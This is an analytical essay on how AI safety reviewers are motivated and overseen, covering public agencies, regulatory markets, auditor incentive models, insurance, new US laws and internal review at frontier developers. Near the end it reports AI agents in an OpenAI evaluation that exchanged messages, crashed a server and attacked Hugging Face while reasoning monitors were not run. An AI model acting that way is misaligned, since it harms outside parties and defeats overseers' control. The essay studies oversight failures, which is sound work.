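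*Regulating by Repute*, a review of Carpenter's book in the *Michigan Law Review*, presents his account as a possible reason to trust regulators even though they have no competitors or profit motive. Although the FDA had no rival drug regulator to take its customers, it could still lose the confidence of doctors and Congress.

Carpenter divided reputation into four parts: whether an agency gets decisions right, has the technical skill to do so, follows proper procedures, and acts morally. He also distinguished three kinds of power that a good reputation supports. Directive power lets an agency order a company to do something, gatekeeping power lets it keep a product off the market, and conceptual power lets it shape the methods and vocabulary that everyone else uses.

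Conceptual power may matter most for the UK AI Security Institute, which cannot block a model. If developers and other governments adopt its tests, the institute will influence many decisions that it has no authority to make. But the FDA's history is an uncertain guide, because the FDA could keep drugs off the market for most of the period Carpenter studied, so companies had to care what it thought of them. It is hard to tell how much of its influence came from reputation and how much from this legal power.

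### What outsiders can observe

Reputation and career concerns both depend on what other people can see of an official's work. Wilson's book sorted agencies by whether managers can observe what staff do and whether they can observe the results. Carpenter (2020), in *On Categories and the Countability of Things Bureaucratic*, describes Wilson as a pioneer of this approach, in which scholars assign organisations to types and then work out the incentives each type would have.

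| Type of agency | Can managers observe the work? | Can managers observe the results? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | A tax office |
| Procedural | Yes | No | An army in peacetime |
| Craft | No | Yes | An army in wartime |
| Coping | No | No | A police force |

AI safety review is mostly procedural. A manager can count tests, read reports and check that staff followed the agreed method, but will rarely find out whether a model that passed would have caused a disaster. The head of a peacetime army is in a similar position, able to inspect drills without knowing whether they would win a war. Managers in this position tend to judge staff by whether they followed procedures, much as Mises expected of public offices.

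Some of the work fits other types. If a tester finds a way to make a model give instructions for a biological weapon, colleagues can repeat the attack to confirm that it works, so this part of the job resembles production. When officials privately persuade a developer to delay a launch, the work is closer to coping, because a manager sees neither the conversation nor the accident it may have prevented.

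Testers can show future employers the serious faults they find, but they have little to show for an equally good search that finds nothing. Those who want to impress employers will therefore prefer to look for striking faults, and may neglect the slower work of establishing that a system is safe enough to release.

### Missions in London, Washington and Brussels

The US Department of Commerce renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, after President Trump replaced President Biden. The change tests whether a mission can survive a new administration.

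In Besley and Ghatak's model, staff who joined for the old mission work less hard under a new one, until people who prefer the new mission replace them. They thought something like this happened in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government tried to change the mission of public services. Unemployment was high, so the government could leave pay much as it was. In the 1990s, when private-sector wages rose and jobs were easier to find, it began to consider incentive schemes like those of private companies. AI researchers today are more like British workers in the 1990s, since an unhappy tester can easily find a well-paid job elsewhere.

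The evidence from CAISI is mixed. Hatheway reported in May 2026 that industry sources had described it to the *New York Times* as "sidelined". The White House was then considering a review of new models before release, and one option would have put intelligence and cybersecurity officials in charge. But a day after news of this plan appeared, CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

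The testing has therefore continued. However, CAISI focuses on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, which politicians of both parties have reason to worry about. The renaming is a weak test of officials' commitment to this part of the mission, because the new government probably wanted much of the same work. A harder test would be whether officials kept doing work that the new government disliked.

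The number of agreements is also weak evidence of how hard the staff work. Resignations would be better evidence, particularly if many people left soon after the renaming and gave the change of mission as their reason. The backgrounds of their replacements would show whether the institute was finding people who preferred the new mission, as Besley and Ghatak's model predicts.

CAISI's mission may also have become less clear. It tests developers' models but describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" within government. If developers praise it, an outsider cannot tell whether its tests are good or it is simply helpful to them. Hatheway argues that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but are not independent of industry influence. Hatheway's evidence is how CAISI works with companies, not any test it got wrong.

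Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, seven months after a change of government, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. According to the career-concerns theory, a narrower mission should make staff work harder, because their results reveal more about their ability. It will probably also lead them to neglect harms outside the mission, even if they see signs of them.

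The UK institute's early senior hires included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI. People who could return to such companies have good reason to show technical skill. They may also have reason to be demanding reviewers if the companies value that when they hire, as a company that wants its own models tested properly might, but perhaps not if the companies mainly want to avoid trouble.

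The EU's AI Office has the most varied task of the three. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has also asked it to support AI innovation in Europe. An official there could build a reputation by investigating a powerful company or by helping European firms to grow. Dewatripont and his colleagues would expect these two missions to weaken incentives and lead politicians to give the Office less freedom. Clearly dividing the staff between the missions would help, since Dewatripont and his colleagues found that officials have stronger incentives when they specialise. The 36 people who use the Office's enforcement powers could then build a reputation for enforcement alone.

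### Looking right and being right

An official's reputation depends on what their audiences believe, and audiences can be wrong. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, made this objection to Carpenter's book in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). In his experience, approving a harmful product could end an official's career, while delaying a beneficial one usually attracted no attention. Officials could therefore protect their reputations by refusing products that patients needed. In AI safety, concern for reputation could instead make reviewers lenient, if the audience they care most about is a government that wants faster growth.

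Political audiences can also change particular decisions. Miller wrote that the FDA approved a female condom of doubtful quality after the health secretary called it a "feminist product" and said delay was unacceptable. If this is correct, the officials pleased the audience with the most power over them without improving the product.

Miller, a critic of strict drug regulation, disagreed with Carpenter even about whether the FDA was gaining or losing power. Carpenter thought its power had declined since the late 1990s, partly because the drug industry had grown stronger. Miller thought the agency's power had grown, citing its larger budgets and its new authority over drug labels and post-approval trials. If two people who knew the agency this well could not agree on this, its reputation is unlikely to be a precise measure of how well it did its job.

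Concern for reputation does more to keep officials to their task when their audience includes people who can check the work. Suppose two AI safety agencies clear the same model. One publishes a well-designed summary in which its experts report finding no serious danger. The other publishes its methods and lets outside researchers repeat the tests. Newspapers may be equally impressed by both, but only the second agency risks embarrassment if its tests were careless, so its staff have a stronger reason to get them right.

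If a test reveals how to build a weapon, publishing the full results would be dangerous, but an agency could still show them to a few specialists with security clearance. Lack of access to the models is a more common obstacle. Hatheway reports that independent organisations without a relationship with an AI company often cannot get full access to its models and training data. Unless that changes, many of the researchers best able to recognise a bad safety test will have to judge an agency by its reports.

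## The view that reviewers should compete for licences and customers

Some writers propose putting reviewers under market pressure instead of relying on their mission or reputation. Private firms would review AI systems for a fee. They would lose customers if they were slow or expensive, and lose their licences if they let dangerous systems through.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic first published a proposal of this kind in 2019. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed AI rules, while the more technically skilled industry bodies do not answer to voters. They propose that governments set the goals and private regulators work out how to meet them. Anthropic would have to pay for this oversight like any other developer, but it could also choose its regulator.

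### How a regulatory market would work

The government sets an outcome, which can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. The government then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve the outcome. Companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but they can choose which and switch later. A private regulator might write rules, collect fines or build software that monitors its customers' AI systems. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers have too many accidents.

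Hadfield and Clark work through the example of biological weapons. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming firm, which attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. An expert group would license firms whose tests give high confidence that a model does not help terrorists make such weapons. At first the experts would have to judge for themselves what counts as high confidence, but they could add precise measures as they learned more.

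In this design, private regulators compete for developers' business only on cost and efficiency, not on safety, because every licensed regulator has to meet the government's standard. Developers therefore push regulators to be cheap and quick, and only the government pushes them to be accurate. If the government does this badly, developers will favour whichever regulator is cheapest and least troublesome.

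Hadfield and Clark want competition mainly because it would attract investment in new ways of testing AI. They doubt that government engineers would invent these, since governments rarely take the financial risks that new technology requires. A private regulator that found a cheaper way to test for the same danger could win customers from its rivals. Private regulators could also work in several countries. A government that trusted only statistical tests could license only the regulators that use them, without first agreeing on a common rule with other governments.

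### Versions that developers can decline

Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a version in which independent verification organisations (IVOs) replace private regulators. The policy analyst Keller Scholl describes it in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The government still sets outcomes and licenses the verifiers, but developers decide whether to take part. Those that obtain a certificate get partial protection from lawsuits over harm their systems cause. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators could fine a customer and keep its business, but Fathom's verifiers can't issue fines, so a strict verifier has to refuse the certificate and risk losing the client.

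Fathom's model law grew out of a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, according to *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026). Ball calls the idea private governance and compares it to bank supervision. Bank supervisors watch how a bank is run over many years rather than approving each loan, so the comparison suggests ongoing oversight of a company more than a test of each model.

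Gabriel Weil, a law professor and a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects to the protection from lawsuits. A developer that might have to pay for any harm has a reason to fix every serious danger it can at a sensible cost. Once protected by a certificate, the developer has a reason to do only what the certificate requires. If the verifier checks for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks, a certified developer may spend less on preventing cyberattacks than it would have with no verifier.

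### Paying auditors so that good ones survive

Good auditing costs more than bad auditing, so good auditors may go out of business. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical game to find out how a government could prevent this. The players are 50 private auditors and 50 AI companies, and the government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones.

Each auditor first chooses whether to be good or poor. A good auditor loses one unit of money on each company it audits and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time. A poor auditor breaks even and catches none. Companies see their auditor's choice before deciding whether to develop AI safely. Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast, which helps a company to reach the market first, but it carries a 60% risk of disaster. An unsafe company that is caught has to slow down to half the speed of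 a safe one. Over time, auditors and companies copy those in their own group that earn more.

The government can offer auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024), the published version of the paper, renames this an "adversarial" incentive. Alternatively, the government can offer a "vigilant" incentive, paying every auditor but taking the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. The table shows what auditors earn when the payment is 1.2 units.

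| How companies behave | Good auditor, adversarial | Poor auditor, adversarial | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if their auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of this size never makes good auditing worthwhile. Companies behave safely when a good auditor is watching, so the auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. In the simulations, auditors stopped investing in good tests, and companies stayed unsafe even where the public would have preferred them to be safe.

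Vigilant payments work when companies adjust their behaviour to the quality of the auditor, as in the last row. A good auditor keeps the money because its companies are safe, while a poor auditor has to give it back. The payment must be larger than the extra cost of good auditing divided by 1 − *p*², where *p* is the chance that a poor auditor catches an unsafe company. If poor auditors catch no unsafe companies, any payment above the extra cost is enough. If they catch half, the payment must exceed that cost by more than a third.

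Even then, some auditors in the simulations remained low-quality. When companies are safe whoever audits them, a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one earns 0.2, so auditors become complacent, and some companies later return to unsafe development. When companies are unsafe whoever audits them, even high-quality auditors lose money.

The model also assumes that the government always finds out when an auditor has missed something. If it found out only one time in ten, a poor auditor would keep nine payments out of ten, and good auditing would be worthwhile only if the payment were more than ten times its extra cost. Bova and colleagues accept that vigilant payments require a government that knows the latest AI systems well and monitors the companies itself, which would be difficult for a government that turned to private auditors because it lacked expertise.

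Public ratings can have the same problem as bounties. An auditor that wins future work by reporting many faults gains little from preventing them and may be tempted to exaggerate. The career-concerns theory implies a similar risk, that testers will look for striking faults to impress employers.

In the model, auditors can also catch too many unsafe companies, which slows development even where the public would have accepted the risk in return for faster progress. Bova and his colleagues compared their market with a government agency that audited companies directly and caught the same share of unsafe ones. The agency prevented more unsafe development but caused many more needless delays, because it kept auditing carefully where private auditors would have stopped. The simulated agency never reduces its effort, so the comparison leaves out the problems that public choice theorists expect in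 real agencies.

How much delay is worth accepting for safety depends heavily on how much an accident would harm outsiders. In one illustration, Bova and his colleagues assumed that unsafe language models had about a 50% risk of disaster and that companies could develop them about four times as fast by skipping precautions. Under those assumptions, auditing mostly caused needless delay. But when they added harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of the benefit of getting new AI sooner, auditing did much more good. Delay is therefore a weaker objection to auditing if a frontier AI accident would mainly hurt outsiders.

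The model does not show that the market Hadfield and Clark describe would work, because it leaves out the main reason for doubt, which is that companies could shop around for a lenient auditor or collude with one. In the model, the government makes the payments that keep good auditors in business, but Bova and his colleagues expect real companies to pay more to auditors who will judge them favourably.

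### Penalties that arrive late or not at all

Scholl thinks that penalties on careless verifiers would be too small and too slow to outweigh the income they gain by pleasing clients. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of $745,000. A verifier paid $1 million a year by one developer would earn that back in nine months. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies lost business at once if they refused to give a generous rating, while the penalties for giving one came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

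Hadfield and Clark would say that their system relies on revoking licences, which takes away all of a verifier's future income. This threatens verifiers much more than a fine does, if they believe the government will carry it out. Scholl gives a reason to doubt that it would. When clients left Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the collapsed energy company Enron, the market lost one of its few large accounting firms, and governments have since avoided destroying others because so few remain.

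The number of verifiers for frontier AI may be smaller still, because there are so few developers to pay them. Suppose five developers of equal size share three verifiers. A verifier with two clients loses half its income if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep both happy. If the government closed one verifier, it would have only two left. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail where only two or three companies develop a type of AI. In the published version of the game, Bova also found that vigilant payments did less good when there were about ten AI companies instead of 50.

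Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from picking a lenient one. Scholl objects that it would also remove the reward for outperforming other verifiers, which was the reason for having a market. A government could restore some of it by giving more assignments to verifiers with better records, but it would need a way to measure which were better. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a shared fund. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

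Weil's more basic objection is that a government needs technical experts and political independence to notice when verifiers are too lenient, and if it had both, it could review AI systems itself. Hadfield and Clark reply that watching five or ten private regulators is easier than watching 1,000 companies, and that regulators would report rivals who cheat. This is a good argument where thousands of companies may use AI, as in hiring or banking. But only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so a government would save little effort by watching their verifiers instead.

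Hadfield and Clark warn that their system would fail if governments neglected to oversee the private regulators. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes followed repeated official reports that oversight of the manufacturer was inadequate. They also see a risk that a serious accident would lead politicians to take over the details of regulation. If developers expected this, they might be less willing to cooperate with private regulators.

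### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to carry insurance against harm they cause to others, and the insurer would assess their safety before setting a price. The insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the risk, and would lose the client if it overestimated it. The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay, which it could do without judging the safety of a model.

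Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because the people who buy a kettle are usually the people it might hurt, so they insist on honest testing. The buyers of an AI model have less reason to insist, since an accident may hurt people who never used it.

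Compulsory insurance would help the careful developer described earlier, which can spend $10 million on testing to remove a 2% chance of an accident costing outsiders $1 billion. An insurer that knew these odds would charge about $20 million more if the developer skipped the testing. A rival that skipped it would therefore be $10 million worse off whether or not an accident happened, because it would pay for the risk in advance. With lawsuits alone, the rival would finish ahead in the 98% of cases where no accident happened.

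This works only for losses that an insurer can afford. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe of that size, the average harm would be $1.6 billion. But an insurer with $20 billion cannot lose more than that, so its average loss would be only $2 million. Competition would push the price of covering this risk towards that amount, about one eight-hundredth of the average harm.

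Weil agrees that insurance cannot deal with the most extreme risks by itself. He argues that it would still reduce them, because better security and closer monitoring of AI agents help prevent both ordinary and extreme accidents. He points to the attack on Hugging Face, a limited accident caused by weakened safeguards and poor containment, which could also cause a much worse one. This is plausible, but an insurer would demand only precautions that cost less than they were likely to save it. It would not ask for a $50 million improvement in containment that removed the catastrophic risk in the example, because the improvement would save it only $2 million on average, although it would save the public $1.6 billion.

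Weil suggests several ways to cover larger losses. Every frontier developer could owe a share of the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do. This would make more money available and give each developer a reason to care how safe its rivals are. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses, so that developers pay for the risks they took. The government could share the largest losses with insurers, as it does for terrorism under a programme that caps total payments at $100 billion a year. That cap is less than 1% of $16 trillion. Congress could raise it for AI, but taxpayers would then bear a risk that somebody has to assess on their behalf.

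For this reason, Weil would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and would keep public oversight of the most extreme dangers. Compulsory insurance could probably replace official review for harms that are fairly common and affordable to cover, such as smaller cyberattacks. It would do much less about the disasters that make many people want frontier AI reviewed, so governments would still need their own experts.

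### What has become law

American lawmakers have adopted parts of the licensing idea, but usually without Hadfield and Clark's requirement that developers buy the service. The table shows the status of the main measures in early October 2026.

| Measure | What it does | What it means for developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's AI law | Lets the consumer-protection department approve up to five IVOs in a pilot lasting several years | A certificate helps in court but does not fully protect them | Enacted in spring 2026 |
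| California's SB 813 | Has a state agency designate IVOs | They may choose an audit, which a court can take into account | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| California's AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence | They need not have an audit | Signed on 9 September 2026 |
| The federal FRONTIER Act | Would license IVOs to audit risk management and report to federal overseers | The largest frontier developers would have to hire one | Introduced in July 2026, not yet passed |

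SB 813 changed a great deal in the California legislature. Weil describes a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of that version.

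The legislature passed the bill on 30 August, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, although Weil had written on 29 July that it had failed. The enacted version, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, became Chapter 179 of the year's laws on 9 September.

The signed law does not include the shield from lawsuits. It makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning of this is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Removing the shield weakens Weil's objection that developers would do only what earns it, but also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

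According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor can therefore do a covered audit by checking a company's procedures. Hadfield and Clark wanted the government to judge private regulators by results, such as how often accidents happen. To become an IVO in California, an auditor has to show expertise in assessing AI risks and explain its methods, but the state has not made the licence depend on whether the companies the auditor checks turn out to be safe.

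AB 1405 does more to keep auditors independent. Auditors may not audit their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest could reasonably be expected to affect their judgement. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. But Mondaq mentions no ban on the developer choosing and paying its auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in.

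The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules. From January 2029, unregistered auditors may not carry out covered audits, so removal would end this part of the auditor's business. This is similar to a company's exit from the market, except that officials decide who has to leave, and they can remove an auditor that is popular with clients.

OpenAI supported both California laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing. Under R Street's theory, a large developer might welcome rules that are costly for smaller rivals. These laws are a poor example of that because they don't require anyone to buy an audit.

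California may go further. The state agency has to send Governor Newsom recommendations by 16 November 2026 on several ideas, including whether IVOs should check frontier developers' safety plans and risk assessments. If such checks became compulsory, developers would have to hire a verifier, but they might still be able to choose a lenient one.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier. But it raises the same problem as the state laws, because developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, according to Weil. The bill has support from both parties, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called in September for a committee vote.

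## The view that reviewers inside AI companies need protection from commercial pressure

Many critics of AI companies think internal safety reviewers already feel too much market pressure, whereas Hadfield and Clark want reviewers to feel more. These reviewers may own shares in the company, depend on its managers for promotion, and work to launch dates that managers set with rivals in mind. In June 2024, a group of current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". According to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry to role focused on AI reasoning*, they did not believe specially designed corporate structures would change this.

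### How approval pays

In the earlier example, extra testing would cost the developer $10 million but save it only $1 million on average, because most of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. An employee who owns 0.01% of the company would bear $1,000 of that cost and avoid an average loss of only $100, so insisting on the testing would leave the employee $900 worse off on average. An executive with a 1% stake would be $90,000 worse off.

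More generally, a reviewer who owns a fraction *s* of the company bears *sc* of the cost of a precaution and saves *spL* on average. The reviewer gains from the precaution only when *pL* is greater than *c*, which is also when the company gains. Shares therefore give reviewers a reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but no reason to count the harm to outsiders, *H*.

A loss of $900 is unlikely to sway someone who believes a model is dangerous. Equity probably matters more to the executives who make the final decision, and to employees who want to speak out after they leave. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he gave up equity to be free to criticise the company.

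For most reviewers, promotion may matter more than shares, and managers can easily see who delayed a launch.

Competition can also affect reviewers who care only about the public. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model might help criminals carry out cyberattacks, but expects a rival to release an equally capable model next month. Blocking the model would delay the danger by a month and might lose the company customers permanently. The reviewer might reasonably conclude that blocking it is pointless, and reviewers at the rival company might be thinking the same.

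A company can also weaken safety work without overruling anyone, by giving it too few people or computers. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer reported that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company was willing to delay releases for safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

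People who resign in protest may not be typical of safety staff. Leike's complaint was also about resources for research, so it is only indirect evidence that OpenAI cleared models it should have held back.

### Who can stop a release

The three best-known frontier developers all have internal reviewers, but give the power to overrule them to different people.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
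|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Anthropic | Safety staff, under the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board of directors |
| Google DeepMind | Safety and research staff | Internal councils | The management and board of its parent company, Alphabet |

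In 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had brought all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The group's leaders serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would combine continuity with fresh perspectives. Rotation may stop a leader from getting used to a bad practice, but a leader who will soon need another job in the same company has a reason not to offend its managers.

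Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an executive who oversees the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, and so helps make decisions as well as advising on them. Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company. They can appoint a majority of the board but do not vote on individual models. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

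Google DeepMind belongs to a company that sells many other products. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the company's plan for any model that reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability. These bodies are part of the company, so their independence depends mostly on its managers.

OpenAI's arrangement gives the most explicit veto to people outside the management, and more is public about how it has worked.

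### The terms of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a commercial arm. In December 2024 it proposed to turn this arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to end the nonprofit's control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, pressed OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose a revised plan in return for certain commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these commitments.

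The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) includes these terms:

- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
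- The committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and must receive the safety information that its directors get.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides.

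The power to go beyond the thresholds matters because a company can write thresholds only for dangers it has thought of. If a model passes every planned test but behaves strangely in some other way, the committee can stop it without having to show that anyone broke a rule.

In the earlier formula's terms, directors must count *H* and ignore lost profit. But most of them also have duties to the company's shareholders on other matters. According to the advocacy publication *OpenAI Report Card*, 9 of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), lawyers and a former OpenAI employee who campaigned over the restructuring doubted that even well-meaning directors could keep the two roles apart. They also noted that shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the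 board in any 12 months.

Even a charity can gain financially from faster releases. The nonprofit's 26% stake in the company was worth about $130 billion at the time, and it receives more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain worried that this would bias the committee's decisions about releases. The committee's members would not receive the money, but they might want it for the nonprofit's work on disease and other causes. The pressure on any one decision is probably weak, because a two-month delay makes little difference to a 15-year target.

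Some directors and executives also have their own business interests. The two people who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). *OpenAI Report Card* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, holds more than $2 billion of shares in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. The rule against considering shareholders' interests therefore covers only some of the financial interests involved, though none of this proves that anyone made a bad safety decision for money.

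### What the committee has done

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and said in September that it would become an independent committee of the board, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee that year. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The committee had four members in November 2025. That month, O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, asked Kolter whether it had ever halted a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

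Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against the company. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had asked for more information before its final review "many other times", which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

His testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models it delayed, for how long, or what changed as a result. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for little they objected to. A request for an extra week of tests would be much weaker evidence of its independence than a refusal to release a flagship product.

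All the members were part-time when Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026. The group found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grant-making and general operations. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

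The committee may have help that outsiders cannot see. For example, the restructuring terms entitle the nonprofit to use the company's employees. But those employees would still depend on the company for shares and promotion, so they would bring some of the commercial pressure with them.

Paul Christiano, an experienced safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September. He does not sit on the company's board, so his appointment met a term that required a second such director by late October. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also thought outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. His appointment gives the committee more expertise, but it came after the most serious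 known failure of safety review at OpenAI.

### Decisions before the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 followed a series of warnings inside OpenAI. Not For Private Gain put together a timeline from company statements and press reports. In May, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not realise how important this was.

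On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed cybersecurity evaluations three days later. The agents attacked Hugging Face the following weekend, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. The company has monitors that read the reasoning its models write down as they work, but did not run them on these evaluations.

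*Not For Private Gain* concluded that the breach was foreseeable and avoidable. The decision to restart testing three days after a crash supports this. But anyone looking back after an accident will notice the warnings that preceded it, and OpenAI may have had many similar warnings that no accident followed. A fair judgement would require its records of those too.

It is also unclear whether commercial pressure caused these decisions. Staff may have continued the evaluations because they were in a hurry to launch a model, or because they misunderstood what the agents were doing. Protecting reviewers from the business would help in the first case, but better monitoring and clearer rules for reporting strange behaviour would do more good in the second.

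The breach also showed that a review focused on releases can miss harm that happens earlier, because the agents did their damage during internal testing, before anyone had to decide whether to release a model. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked about the testing. But no public record shows whether anyone told it about the earlier incidents, or whether it had a part in the decision to resume. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

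If nobody told the committee, it needs to hear from staff sooner. If it knew and let the testing continue, more information would not have been enough, and the public would have reason to question its judgement or independence. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation of the breach, which may establish whether the committee knew.

### Safety rules that a company can rewrite

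Internal reviewers often have to measure a model against rules that their own company wrote. In its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the models it was building. It dropped this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the world could become less safe. This may be correct, since if the most careful of four equally advanced companies drops out of a race, the other three will probably continue. A pledge that managers do not intend to keep is also of little use.

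However, the change means the rule protects internal reviewers least when competition is strongest, which is when they most need it. Under the old pledge, a reviewer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could point to a promise the company had already made. Now the reviewer may also have to win an argument about how far ahead the company is, which executives will usually know more about. Anthropic now publishes reports on the risks of its models, so outsiders can at least criticise its reasoning.

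OpenAI has two sets of rules. Its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is a voluntary policy. In May 2026 it also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and with the EU's code of practice. SB 53 exposes the company to penalties if it breaks the second document, and Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had promised less in it:

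| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable) |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of danger | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such commitment |
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers and safeguards | No such role |
| Models in use only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

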